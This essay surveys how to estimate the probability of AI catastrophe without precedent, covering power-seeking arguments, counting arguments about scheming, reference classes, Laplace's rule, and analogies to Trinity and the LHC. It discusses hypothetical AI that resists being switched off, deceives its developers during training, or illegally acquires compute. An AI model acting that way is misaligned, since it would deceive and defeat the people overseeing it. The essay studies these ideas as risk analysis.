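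*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) makes the appeal to ignorance precise by giving an imaginary AI random goals. Each possible outcome gets a value between 0 and 1, and any assignment of values is as likely as the same values shuffled among the outcomes. A simple case shows why such an AI would tend to pursue power. Suppose it can let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among 99 others. Ignoring ties, each of the 100 outcomes is equally likely to have the highest value, so there is a 99 percent chance that the AI would choose to stay on.

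But if one choice leads to outcomes A and B, and another to C and D, neither gives the AI more power, and it could prefer either. Tarsney concludes that there is "an element of truth" in the idea that agents seek power by default, but that it may not predict much, because often nobody can tell which option gives more power without knowing the agent's goals. He thinks the idea is more useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, which is the case the pessimists care about most.

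Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that an agent can want something useful without being willing to do anything to get it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The pessimists have to show that AI agents would seek so much power that humanity permanently lost its own, not just that their goals differ from ours. An AI that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would also have the wrong goals, but nobody would need to fear it.

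An AI with random goals would probably lack Thorstad's scruples, as a pessimist could reply, but developers don't choose goals at random. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, by his own account far from the best model, whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer faster, and it refused for sensible reasons. This shows that an AI needn't interpret instructions as crudely as AIs do in the famous thought experiments. The refusal is much weaker evidence about how a superintelligence would act, since companies train their models to give answers like that.

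*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that taking power from humanity would serve a wide range of goals, and considers the objection that trying to do so would also have drawbacks for the AI. Whether an AI would benefit from trying depends largely on whether its goal is open-ended. An AI that wants to maximise pleasure can always use more power, while one that only wants to have fun tonight has little use for it. We have to study how people build and train an AI to know which sort of goal it is likely to have.

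### What counting predicts about neural networks

Joe Carlsmith, a researcher on AI risk, makes a similar argument about scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while planning to pursue its own. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal and still behave well in training, because behaving well would help it gain power later. An AI that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to do equally well. There are in a sense more possible schemers than non-schemers that would do well in training, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

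Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answer with a parody. A neural network can fit its training examples and do anything with new ones. Since there are far more ways to get the new examples wrong than right, the same reasoning implies that networks should fail on everything they haven't seen.

Their example is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 sums. There are 100 million possible sums and 19,999 possible answers, so the number of functions that get all the training examples right is 19,999 to the power of 99,999,008. The share of these that get even half of the other sums right is too small for standard high-precision software to calculate. Yet networks trained on such problems do learn to add.

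Networks can learn functions that fit their training data but fail on new examples. Tom Goldstein and colleagues, whose experiments Belrose and Pope describe, rewarded networks for failing on examples outside the training set. The resulting networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on the rest. Ordinary training passed close to many such networks but still ended at one that was 98.5 percent accurate on new examples, so it doesn't pick at random from the networks that fit the training data.

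Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which gives every possible outcome the same probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. It works for the faces of a die because people make dice so that each face is equally likely to land up. If we applied it to every angle at which a die could come to rest, we would wrongly expect dice to balance on a corner often.

They then conclude that the chance of AI spontaneously scheming is perhaps 0.1 percent or less. This doesn't follow from their criticism of counting, because refuting a reason to expect scheming only returns us to not knowing. Their other arguments are very brief. One is that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour dramatically when it noticed subtle signs that it could escape. The figure of 0.1 percent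 depends on arguments like this one, which would have to be extremely strong to support it.

### Better ways to count

Defenders of the counting argument replied that Belrose and Pope should have counted the combinations of a network's internal settings, which determine its behaviour. Many more combinations produce a simple function than a complicated one, so we should expect networks to learn addition after all.

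In a later comment under Belrose and Pope's essay, Steven Byrnes applied this to goals. A list of possible goals that starts with "aardvark" and "abacus" is much longer than one containing only "helpfulness". It also takes less information to specify an AI whose goal is whatever happens to be in its memory than one whose goal is to be helpful. Training wouldn't correct this, because a capable schemer would give the right answers whatever its goal was. Byrnes accepts that deception takes extra computation, which is evidence against scheming, and that we learn almost nothing from counting if we have other reasons to think an AI can't scheme.

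A commenter who disagreed described an AI trained to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the AI learned to go right instead of looking for the coin. The researchers fixed this by moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training episodes, although a vast number of strange goals would also have fitted those episodes. This is good evidence against the claim that training nearly always produces the wrong goal. But Byrnes thinks the game-playing AI was far too simple to scheme, so we can't learn much from the experiment about systems that could.

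*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) uses a famous puzzle, Bertrand's paradox, to show that there may be no correct way to count. Draw a triangle with equal sides inside a circle so that its corners touch the edge, then draw a random straight line from one point on the circle to another. The chance that the line is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how we choose it:

| How we choose the line | Chance that it is longer |
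|---|---|
| Pick both of its ends at random on the circle | 1/3 |
| Pick a random point on a radius and draw the line through it at right angles to the radius | 1/2 |
| Pick its midpoint at random inside the circle | 1/4 |

Each method treats its possibilities as equally likely, and the question doesn't specify which method to use. Similarly, the chance that a "random" AI goal is dangerous has no definite value until someone specifies the process that produces the goals.

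One commenter objected that friendly goals would make up a tiny share on almost any method of counting. *Counting arguments in AI safety* replies that this just counts the methods, then gives a better answer from biology. Among all the sets of DNA that could produce something at least as clever as a mouse, hardly any would give it legs. Yet evolution has produced many clever animals with legs, because it selects for them. Nobody knows how hard it would be to make a training process that selects as reliably for AI systems that don't kill us. The paper is sceptical of anyone, optimist or pessimist, who claims to know what future AI will want, but argues that counting provides a little evidence when people know nothing about the training.

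People have also used counting to argue that there is nothing to fear. *Counting arguments and AI* describes a 2024 paper by van Rooij and coauthors, who claim to have proved that learning human-like intelligence from data is intractable. Their argument relies on the number of possible situations, which is about 10²⁷⁰ for even a fifteen-minute conversation. The reply, much as with addition, is that the problems people care about aren't random, and a learning system can exploit their structure.

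### When ignorance favours caution

Even if nobody can say how likely disaster is, people still have to decide whether to build AI, and that depends on the stakes as well as the odds. Suppose going ahead brings a gain of 10 if all goes well and a loss of 100 if it ends in disaster, while refusing brings neither. If the chance of disaster is *p*, the average result of going ahead is

10(1 − *p*) − 100*p* = 10 − 110*p*.

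This is above zero only if *p* is below 10/110, or about 9 percent. Someone who thinks there is an 85 percent chance that all will go well should therefore refuse. In general, the highest acceptable risk is the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss:

| Gain | Loss | Going ahead pays if the chance of disaster is below |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 10 | 100 | 9.1% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1.0% |
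| 1,000 | 100 | 91% |

So a person can favour caution without believing that disaster is likely. But Cowen would reject the assumption that refusing brings no loss. If refusing brings a loss of 20, perhaps because people die of diseases that AI would have cured, going ahead is better whenever *p* is below 27 percent. With a loss of 45, the limit is 50 percent, and with a loss of 100, going ahead is better unless disaster is certain. Refusing is also less attractive if a rival would build the same system anyway, because the risk would remain and the rival would get much of the gain. Cowen too relies on past cases when he argues that countries won't agree to hold back, since his evidence is that they can't make the United Nations work or revive the World Trade Organization.

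People can end a delay, unlike a permanent refusal, but they can't undo extinction. Suppose a safe outcome is worth 10, disaster is worth −100 and refusal is worth 0. If the chance of disaster is 5 percent, going ahead at once is worth 4.5 on average, so it beats never going ahead. But suppose a delay that reduced the value by 1 would reveal for certain whether the system was safe. People would then go ahead only in the 95 percent of cases where it was, and waiting would be worth 8.5 on average. If the delay taught them nothing, waiting would be worth only 3.5, and they should go ahead at once. The case for waiting therefore depends heavily on whether research on weaker systems can show how a superintelligence would behave, which Yudkowsky and Barak disagree about.

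All these calculations require some value for *p*. *Knightian uncertainty* notes that people who can't supply one may be tempted to adopt the maximin rule, choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the first example, that means refusing, because gaining nothing is better than losing 100. But the rule would give the same answer if the gain were a million, or if the chance of disaster were one in a trillion. And if humanity might die out for some other reason without AI's help, both options have the same worst outcome, and the rule can't choose between them.

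If no precedent applies, the stakes are also uncertain. We would still know that extinction would kill everyone alive. But the size of the gain from AI, and how much people would lose by delaying it, depend on what AI would do for them, which people usually estimate from earlier technologies. Without that evidence, the loss from extinction is the easiest of the three to judge. That may make caution more appealing, but the gain could also be much larger than anyone expects.

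In the discussion under *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a commenter tried to show that everyone has some probability in mind by proposing a bet about a separate world whose fate can't affect you. You win a billion dollars if superintelligence doesn't kill everyone there, and lose one cent if it does. Almost anybody would accept, but that shows only that they think the chance of survival is better than about one in 100 billion. Deciding whether the risk is above or below 9 percent requires a far more precise estimate, and it isn't obvious how to get one without any past cases.

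## Assigning probabilities when nothing similar has happened

The principle of indifference, which assigns every possible outcome the same probability, needs no past cases, but its answer depends on how we divide up the outcomes. If we list two outcomes, that superintelligence turns out well or that it turns out badly, the chance of disaster is 1/2. If we list four (people stay in charge and prosper, people stay in charge and are no better off, AI takes over and treats them well, or AI kills them), it is 1/4.

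Richard Price, who published Thomas Bayes's essay on probability in 1764, saw a version of this problem. As Zabell (1992) recounts in *Predicting the Unpredictable*, Price imagined a die with an unknown number of sides. Before the first throw, nobody can list the sides, so nobody can divide the probability among them. The first throw shows only that the die has the side that came up.

### Laplace's rule

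The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised the rule of succession, which combines equal chances with a record of past cases. If an event has happened in *k* of *n* cases, the rule gives it a chance of (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2) next time. For a disaster that has never happened, the chance is 1/(*n* + 2). With no past cases this is 1/2, as in the two-outcome list, and each case without a disaster lowers it, but never to zero.

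The rule assumes that the event has some fixed chance and that, before any evidence, every value from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. To see where the formula comes from, imagine rolling a white ball along a shelf so that it stops at a random point, then rolling *n* red balls the same way. A red ball that stops to the left of the white one counts as a disaster. If all *n* stop to the right, the shelf has *n* + 1 balls and *n* + 2 gaps, counting those at the ends. If we know only the order of the balls, the next one is equally likely to land in any gap. Only one gap is to the left of the white ball, so the chance that the next ball is a disaster is 1/(*n* + 2).

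The rule gives extinction a chance of 1/6 if AI is counted as the next technological revolution after four that humanity survived, but about 1/10,000 if AI is counted as the next invention after 10,000 that humanity survived. AI belongs in both classes and both records are accurate, yet the first estimate is almost 1,700 times the second.

Laplace also had a version for more than two outcomes, in which an outcome that has never happened gets a probability of 1/(*n* + *t*), where *t* is the number of possible outcomes. With four outcomes, the chance of disaster is 1/8 after four revolutions and 1/10,004 after 10,000 inventions. As cases accumulate, the way we divided up the outcomes matters less, but our choice of cases matters just as much, because the rule gives every case equal weight, whether it is a new kind of stapler or the atomic bomb.

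Nobody could look back on a historical record that included human extinction. Some writers think this biases the record, much as a survey of returning soldiers would miss the dead. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that it doesn't. One reason to agree is that people are more likely to survive when the risk is low, so survival is evidence of low risk even though only survivors can observe it. The philosopher John Leslie gives the example of a prisoner who survives a firing squad and should therefore suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose. But surviving four revolutions is only weak evidence of low risk. If each had carried a 10 percent chance of extinction, humanity would still have had about a two-in-three chance of surviving all four.

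Philosophers call this dependence on the chosen class the reference class problem. The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that every informative account of probability has some version of it, not just those that define probability by counting cases. If probability is calculated by giving each possible outcome an equal chance, it depends on how the outcomes are listed. If it is a physical tendency of some set-up, it depends on which features count as part of the set-up. People who define probability as a degree of belief can avoid the problem by letting everyone believe whatever they like, but then a probability is no guide to what to do. If they require beliefs to fit the evidence, they have to decide which evidence is relevant.

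Hájek concluded that probabilities are always conditional. On this view, disaster has one probability given that AI is the fifth revolution and another given that it is one more invention, and neither is the true probability. He conceded that we still have to decide which one to act on.

*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) argues that statistical methods can reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, although they can't solve it for an individual case. A hospital with a million patients, for example, can check whether its predictions hold up among smokers, among women over sixty and among people in both groups. Predictions about superintelligence can't be checked this way, because humanity will find out what happens only once.

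### Kinds of event nobody has seen

Laplace's rule requires a complete list of possible outcomes, and AI might do things that nobody has thought to list. Zabell compares this kind of surprise to that of an explorer who enters a new region expecting to see black crows and comes across a giant panda. The explorer had never thought of pandas, so he had never judged how likely he was to see one.

In 1838, the English mathematician Augustus De Morgan proposed a way to assign a probability to seeing something new. If we know of *t* kinds of thing and have made *N* observations, the probability that the next observation is of a new kind is 1/(*N* + *t* + 1). By this rule, an explorer who knows three kinds of bird and has made 16 sightings should put the chance that the next is a new kind at 1/20.

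Zabell explains the rule with an urn that starts with one black ball and one ball of each known colour. We draw a ball at random and put it back. If it was coloured, we add another of the same colour. If it was black, we add a ball of a colour not yet in the urn. The urn always holds just one black ball, so the chance of getting a new colour falls as we add other balls.

De Morgan didn't properly justify this, and it looks arbitrary. But Zabell, drawing on work by the mathematician John Kingman, shows that it follows from a natural way of representing ignorance. We can't give a probability to a panda before we have thought of one, but we can give a probability to a pattern, such as the first and fourth animals being the same kind and the second and third each being new. In *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, Schipper develops this idea for decision-making, where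 a person can have beliefs about whether the next thing will be new without any belief about what it will be.

This answers the claim that we can't allow for the unimaginable, but it doesn't tell us how much to allow for AI. A new kind of outcome may be a pleasant one. Someone has to choose the weight of the black ball, and if it is five times as likely to come up as any other single ball, the explorer's probability rises from 1/20 to 5/24. The rule also assumes that the order of the observations makes no difference. This is reasonable for birds in a forest that isn't changing, but inventions have become more powerful over time, so the first few thousand are a poor guide to the latest.

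In practice, people use judgement to decide how much probability to assign to unforeseen dangers. A table of estimates in *The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks* lists the existential risk from unforeseen man-made dangers as about 1 in 30, the same as for engineered pandemics, and the risk from AI with the wrong goals as 1 in 10.

*Dark Speculation* (2025) proposes to lengthen the list of dangers instead. One group would write detailed stories about possible AI catastrophes, and insurance underwriters, working separately, would estimate the probability and cost of each. Officials would then combine the results. Keeping the groups apart should make it less likely that a gripping story inflates the underwriters' estimates. But underwriters normally rely on records of past losses, and here they would have none, so the method is better at finding overlooked dangers than at measuring them.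 The paper accepts that deep uncertainty would remain.

### A survey of reference classes

Freitas-Groff gathered the reference classes that people had suggested for superhuman AI and calculated what each implies about human extinction. These are the results for the first fifty years:

| Reference class | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate | Ordinary average | Geometric average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
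| Other species after a more capable one arrives | 0% | 67% | 6.7% | 0.52% |
| Inventions that might have seemed threatening | 0.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Products with serious defects | almost 0% | 58.5% | 2.3% | 0.06% |
| Harm from AI systems so far | 0% | 0.10% | 0.07% | 0.14% |
| Other threats to human survival, such as asteroids | 0% | 0.06% | 0.005% | 0.0004% |

One of these figures must be wrong, because the geometric average for AI systems is higher than the highest estimate used to calculate it. Another class, governments and companies, is relevant only to how much of the world's resources AI might control.

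Freitas-Groff used these classes to get a range of 1/10,000 to 1/6 for the probability of extinction by 2070, with an average of 0.03 to 4 percent. The two ends of the range match the results of Laplace's rule for 10,000 inventions and four revolutions only by coincidence. Freitas-Groff used a slightly different rule for inventions, 1/(2*n* + 2), and no such rule for the other classes.

The two averages differ by a factor of more than 100 although they summarise the same estimates. For example, the ordinary average of 10 percent and 0.01 percent is about 5 percent, while their geometric average, the square root of their product, is about 0.3 percent. A few high estimates dominate an ordinary average, while very low ones greatly reduce a geometric average. Choosing between them is a further judgement that we cannot settle by looking at past cases.

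There is as much room for judgement within a single class, where one wave of extinctions can support estimates from 0.1 to 50 percent. About half of all species of very large animals died out after humans spread across the world, so someone who thinks AI will resemble humans might start at 50 percent. But the other great apes are clever too and apparently never caused an extinction, so Freitas-Groff also divides the figure among all eight species of great ape, which gives 6 percent. Dividing it among 450 species of primate gives 0.1 percent.

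Freitas-Groff listed inventions that people at the time might have feared would end humanity. Counting about 90 inventions separately gives a 0.5 percent chance of extinction over ten years, while grouping them into about ten categories gives 4.5 percent. Surviving ten categories also rules out very little. If each had carried a 37 percent chance of extinction, humanity would still have had a 1 percent chance of surviving them all.

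Freitas-Groff gives the most weight to the species class and admits that the weights are intuitive. The survey still shows what a person has to believe to reach a given estimate. The more someone relies on what people did to other animals, the more worried they should be. Most of the classes don't support a chance of extinction above 50 percent, so anyone who puts the risk at 90 percent needs an argument about causes. So does anyone who puts it at one in a million, unless they rely almost entirely on threats such as asteroids.

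### Why asteroids are easier

Nobody has seen an asteroid ten kilometres wide hit the Earth, yet astronomers know roughly how often it happens. Smaller asteroids hit much more often, and craters and telescope surveys show how quickly impacts become rarer as size increases. Suppose asteroids 100 metres wide hit every 10,000 years, and impacts become a hundred times rarer with each tenfold increase in width. Then a ten-kilometre asteroid should hit about every 100 million years. Physics helps us estimate the damage, because an asteroid ten times as wide has a thousand times the volume and so, at the same speed, a thousand times the energy.

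Astronomers can also check the sky for this century's asteroids. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an impact by a body more than ten kilometres wide at 1 in 1.5 million in an average century. For this century he puts it at 1 in 150 million, because astronomers have found nearly all the bodies of that size and none is heading for us. Freitas-Groff lists these as yearly chances, which must be a slip, since an impact every 1.5 million years would mean more than forty since the one that killed the dinosaurs. The slip hardly affects the survey's averages.

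Extrapolation is much less reliable without the physics. Freitas-Groff adapts an extrapolation from Millett and Snyder-Beattie, who fitted a curve to the deaths in past biological attacks and extended it to an attack that kills eight billion people. For terrorism, it gives a probability of about 1 in 90,000 a year. The result depends heavily on the slope of the curve. If the chance of exceeding a given death toll falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the toll, about one in 28,000 attacks that kill at least ten people would kill everybody. The figure drops to one in 800 million if the chance falls in inverse proportion to the toll itself. We can learn very little from small attacks about which curve continues that far.

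Freitas-Groff tried the same thing with accidents involving AI and compared it to fitting a square peg into a round hole. At most a few dozen incidents had killed anyone. The fitted curves even gave a higher chance of extinction from one year of AI than from all the AI companies founded since 1982.

Data on more accidents would make the curve smoother but not much more useful, because an AI takeover would not be a larger version of a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian. A large asteroid, by contrast, does damage in the same way as a small one, with more energy.

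### The claim that the answer depends on the framework

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, an essay from February 2026, tries to explain why asteroids and AI are so different. It calls a probability canonical if reasonable people with different scientific outlooks would reach nearly the same number from the available evidence. Asteroid risk is canonical because every new measurement of an orbit bears directly on the chance of an impact, so people who start with very different estimates end up with similar ones. The essay argues that the risk of an AI catastrophe isn't canonical, even for a perfect reasoner with unlimited computing power.

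The essay's example is a disagreement between Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom compared building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone now alive will die anyway if nothing changes. Yudkowsky answered with a parable about an "Asteroid of Immortality", in which this reasoning sounds like a cult's. The essay treats each outlook as a language for writing theories. Each extra bit needed to write a theory (the amount of information in one yes-or-no choice) halves its starting probability. If the story of an AI that deceives its makers takes ten more bits in one language than in the other, its starting probability is about a thousand times lower in that language.

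Evidence normally corrects such differences. By Bayes's theorem, a person's new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. Suppose one person puts the chance of disaster at 80 percent, or odds of 4 to 1, and another puts it at 10 percent, or 1 to 9. A year then passes without a catastrophe. If that was equally likely under both hypotheses, the likelihood ratio is 1, and neither person has a reason to change their estimate.

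According to the essay, averaging over many theories does not guarantee a stable answer, because changing the language makes whole groups of theories longer or shorter together. If disaster has an 80 percent chance under one group of theories and a 5 percent chance under the other, a person who gives the first group 95 percent of the weight gets an average of about 76 percent. Someone who gives it 5 percent of the weight gets about 9 percent.

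More eventful news may not help either, because people can read it in opposite ways. Suppose a new model finds many unknown security flaws in software. In the essay's illustration, a follower of Yudkowsky thinks AI is becoming too powerful to control and raises their estimate of the chance of disaster. A follower of Bostrom expects the shock to push governments into regulating AI, and lowers theirs. Enough such news may move their estimates further apart.

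The essay also argues that the event has no agreed definition. One common definition is the permanent loss of humanity's potential, but nobody can confirm that a loss is permanent by observing it for a limited period, because people might recover later. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves surveys rival definitions, including some based on how much the expected value of the future falls. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that people could gradually lose control of their institutions without any single catastrophe, so an estimate for one specified disaster would omit that possibility.

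This part of the argument is right about vague definitions, but it applies to only some of the disagreement. The question of whether any human will be alive on 1 January 2071 is clear, yet people's answers to it still differ enormously.

### Whether present AI systems tell the hypotheses apart

The February 2026 argument depends on the premise that the safe and disastrous hypotheses predict the same evidence, which is false for some of them. If AI had a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe every year, the probability of six years without one would be only 53 percent, compared with nearly 100 percent if a catastrophe were practically impossible. The six years without a catastrophe therefore favour the second hypothesis by almost two to one.

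The premise is true of the pessimists who expect no catastrophe until an AI can take over. But the essay goes too far when it says that even a thousand years of safe AI would leave everyone's starting beliefs unchanged. If the AI systems of those years had been strong enough to take over, the first few decades would have refuted the pessimists.

Years without a disaster are also only a small part of the evidence. Researchers can observe whether models pursue goals that nobody gave them, and whether they behave differently when their inputs suggest that nobody is watching. Suppose a test result has a 60 percent chance of occurring if AI is on course for disaster and a 30 percent chance if it is safe. Seeing that result doubles the odds of disaster. Five such results, if independent, would multiply the odds by 32 and raise a 10 percent probability of disaster to 78 percent. Real results are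 rarely independent, since one quirk of training can show up in many tests, so the true factor would be smaller than 32 but still greater than 1.

A defender of the essay could answer that either side can adopt whatever account of present systems fits the facts and add its own prediction of how things will end. People do argue like this, but the essay's own method assigns a lower starting probability to a theory that needs a new exception after every surprise. Each exception takes more bits to write, and each bit halves that probability. A theory that predicted the results without the exceptions becomes more probable relative to it.

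Opposite readings of the same news can be tested too. Someone might lower their estimate after hearing that thousands of security flaws have been found, because they expect governments to respond. If two years pass and no new rules appear, they ought to raise it again.

The premise is strongest for an AI that hides its intentions, since ordinary tests can't tell it from an honest one. This mainly affects one step in the argument for disaster, the chance that an AI would try to take over. Suppose the evidence convinced everyone that there is an 80 percent chance that someone will build an AI able to take over, and a 50 percent chance that it would succeed if it tried. If the chance that it would try could be anywhere from 1 to 90 percent, the overall risk is between 0.4 and 36 percent. That range is narrower than the 0 to 100 percent of complete ignorance, but it still includes both superforecasters'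 and experts' typical estimates of extinction, and the 9 percent limit from the earlier example of a gain of 10 and a loss of 100.

The essay accepts that the range has limits. It also suggests a way to narrow it, which is for rival camps to agree in advance on an event that would have to come before a disaster, and on what seeing it would mean. One candidate is an AI acquiring $100 million worth of computing power illegally and without human help. Suppose both camps agree that this has a 50 percent chance of happening by a certain date if we are heading for disaster, and a 5 percent chance if we aren't. These would be the effects on the people who started at 80 and 10 percent:

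| | Started at 80% | Started at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| The event happens | 98% | 53% |
| It doesn't happen | 68% | 6% |

They still disagree, but now a single observation can move both of them in the same direction, and several more would bring them much closer together. Hickman similarly advises forecasting the steps that might lead to disaster. It is hard, though, to find steps that both sides accept as necessary. A pessimist who expects an AI to deceive people patiently would want an event that the AI couldn't avoid or conceal, but such an AI may be able to avoid buying computing power illegally, and to conceal the purchase if it makes one.

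## Naming what is new about AI and keeping the other precedents

People can ask which lessons from past cases apply to AI even if they disagree about the probability of disaster. Localised novelty is the view that AI is new in particular respects, and that each difference rules out only the inferences it affects. Someone who takes this view names what has changed, lists the steps by which a past case reached its outcome, and drops any inference that relies on a changed step. They keep the other inferences, whether comforting or alarming.

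The Spanish conquest of the Aztec empire is an alarming precedent for AI. Smallpox killed a large part of the population, and tens of thousands of local people who resented Aztec rule fought on the Spanish side. An AI carries no germs, so we can't infer that it would face people weakened by an epidemic, unless it caused one deliberately. But some people might side with an AI for their own advantage, so the conquest is still evidence that a small group of newcomers can win power by exploiting rivalries among the people already there.

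The same reasoning applies to nuclear arms control, a reassuring precedent. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, points out that nuclear fission requires rare materials and complex infrastructure, whereas AI models spread cheaply once a company releases them. So arms treaties are poor evidence that governments could stop a released model from spreading, though this doesn't show that governments would fail. The treaties are better evidence that governments could control the training of the largest models, which takes enormous numbers of chips in buildings that are hard to hide.

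### What makes a past case relevant

The philosopher John Norton argues in *The Material Theory of Induction* (2021) that no universal rule determines which inferences from past cases are good, because good ones always depend on facts about their subject. In an example from Norton's earlier work, chemists who find that a few samples of bismuth melt at 271°C can safely conclude that all bismuth does, but they can infer little about other wax from a few samples. The two inferences have the same form, but only the first is safe, because bismuth is an element and "wax" is a name for many different mixtures.

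Norton explains analogies in the same way. In 1610 Galileo saw points of light on the dark part of the moon, just ahead of the advancing sunlight. The points grew and joined the bright part. Peaks on Earth catch the sun before the plains below them, so he concluded that the moon has mountains. According to Norton, the general resemblance between the moon and the Earth did very little to justify this conclusion, and Galileo relied instead on the fact that sunlight travels in straight lines and casts shadows on both.

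That fact also let him calculate the mountains' height. He took the moon's radius to be 1,000 miles and saw peaks lit up about 100 miles beyond the edge of the sunlight. By Pythagoras's theorem, their height was √(1,000² + 100²) − 1,000, or almost 5 miles, and Galileo gave it as more than four. The comparison with Earth fails for the moon's large dark areas, which look like seas but have no water in them.

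Paul Bartha, another philosopher, agrees that there is no universal rule but thinks Norton's account excludes too much good reasoning. Bartha (2020) argues in *Norton's material theory of analogy* that people often use an analogy sensibly before they know what general fact connects the two cases. For example, the square has the largest area of all rectangles with the same perimeter, which makes it plausible that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with the same total edge length.

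We can check by going through the proof for rectangles. If the two sides add up to *c* and one of them is *x*, the area is *x*(*c* − *x*), which is largest when *x* is half of *c*. Boxes have similar formulas for volume and edge length, and a similar method for finding the maximum. We can see that each step of the proof has a counterpart for boxes without a theorem about shapes in any number of dimensions.

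Bartha turns this into a test. The person offering the analogy first explains how the past case reached its outcome. Bartha calls the features that this explanation relies on "critical factors." The analogy passes if we know that the new case shares at least one critical factor and don't know of any that it lacks. Passing means that the conclusion is worth investigating, not that it is probable.

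This is useful for AI because nobody has a general law that covers both electric motors and language models. We can still go through the steps of electrification, keep those that AI shares, drop those it lacks and treat the rest as unknown. In a reply to Bartha and other critics, Norton insists that whether an inference works in a given setting is a question of fact, which suggests looking for evidence about whether AI shares the unknown steps.

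Engineers have investigated one such analogy in detail. Hot gas flowing through a pipe loses momentum and heat to the walls in similar ways, so they hoped to calculate heat loss from friction, which is easier to measure. Measurements showed that this works roughly for gases in turbulent flow but fails for liquids and for smooth flow.

### Whether a bomb could set the air on fire

In July 1945 the United States tested the first atomic bomb at the Trinity site in New Mexico. No earlier explosion had been nearly as hot. The physicist Edward Teller had worried that the heat might fuse nuclei in the air, releasing more heat until the whole atmosphere burned. He took the problem to colleagues including Hans Bethe, who headed the bomb project's theoretical division, according to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Bethe found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations.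 Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* quotes him as saying, "I didn't believe it from the first minute."

Teller later worked through the problem with Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin. Their report dates from August 1946, a year after the test, so it may not match the wartime reasoning exactly. For the atmosphere to burn, four things had to happen:

1. The bomb makes some air hot enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse.
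2. Fusion releases energy into that air.
3. The air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy as radiation.
4. The heat spreads and starts the same process in the air around it.

The bomb changed the first step, because nobody had ever heated air that much, but physicists already understood well how hot gas loses energy. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three men assumed the worst, that two nuclei would react whenever they collided. Even with that assumption, they calculated that the air would lose energy faster than it gained it at every temperature. They concluded that "no self-propagating chain of nuclear reactions is likely to be started", as quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

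The margin of safety shrank as the temperature rose. At about 100 billion degrees, the losses were less than three times the gains. But even if all the energy had gone into the air, heating a large enough ball of air to that temperature would have required the complete fission of about 1,500 tonnes of bomb material, compared with the roughly six kilograms of plutonium in the Trinity bomb.

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller admitted that their argument was complicated and lacked good experimental data, and that the air might burn in some less simple way, so they recommended further work. Earlier in 1946, before an underwater bomb test, the physicist Percy Bridgman had raised something close to the novelty objection, writing that even the best mind couldn't imagine everything that might happen so far into new territory. Bethe (1946) called such concern "very well taken" in an article the same month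 on whether a bomb could set off the air or the sea.

Bridgman was right about imagination, but an energy budget covers many possibilities no one has imagined, because any fire has to gain energy faster than it loses it. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, physicists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, calculated what it would take to burn the oceans. The oceans would need twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as they contain, and a 20-million-megaton bomb to ignite them.

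### Whether a collider could destroy the Earth

The Large Hadron Collider, a machine near Geneva that smashes protons together, raised a similar fear. Its designers planned collisions of 14 TeV (trillion electron volts), more than any earlier machine had reached, and some people worried that it would make tiny black holes that would swallow the Earth. Physicists expected any such black hole to decay in about 10⁻²⁷ seconds, but nobody had observed this. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, therefore asked what would happen if the black holes did not decay.

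The collider was new, but it produced a kind of collision that already happened in nature. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been hitting the atmosphere for billions of years, in collisions of more than 100 TeV. If the collider could make black holes, cosmic rays must have already made them without destroying the Earth.

But Giddings and Mangano found an important difference between the collider's collisions and those of cosmic rays. The collider's two beams meet head-on, so a black hole could emerge slowly enough for the Earth's gravity to hold it. A cosmic ray hits a particle that is almost still, so the resulting black hole would keep nearly all of the ray's momentum. The Earth would still stop an electrically charged black hole with a mass of up to about 7 TeV, and the sun would stop heavier ones, but a neutral black hole would fly through both. The Earth's survival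 is therefore no evidence about neutral black holes from the collider, because the ones that cosmic rays made would never have stopped inside the Earth.

So Giddings and Mangano looked for a better precedent. White dwarfs and neutron stars, the collapsed remains of dead stars, are dense enough to stop a fast neutral black hole, and cosmic rays have been hitting them too. The collider could make black holes only if gravity is much stronger than usual at very short distances. How quickly they would grow depends on how far this extra strength reaches:

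| How far the extra strength reaches | What follows if black holes don't decay |
|---|---|
| Less than about 20 nanometres | One inside the Earth would grow too slowly to matter before the sun dies |
| More than about 1.5 nanometres | Cosmic rays would have destroyed dense stars that have in fact lasted a billion years or more |

These ranges overlap, so together they cover every possible distance. Giddings and Mangano also chose pessimistic assumptions, such as the fastest possible growth inside the Earth and the slowest inside a star.

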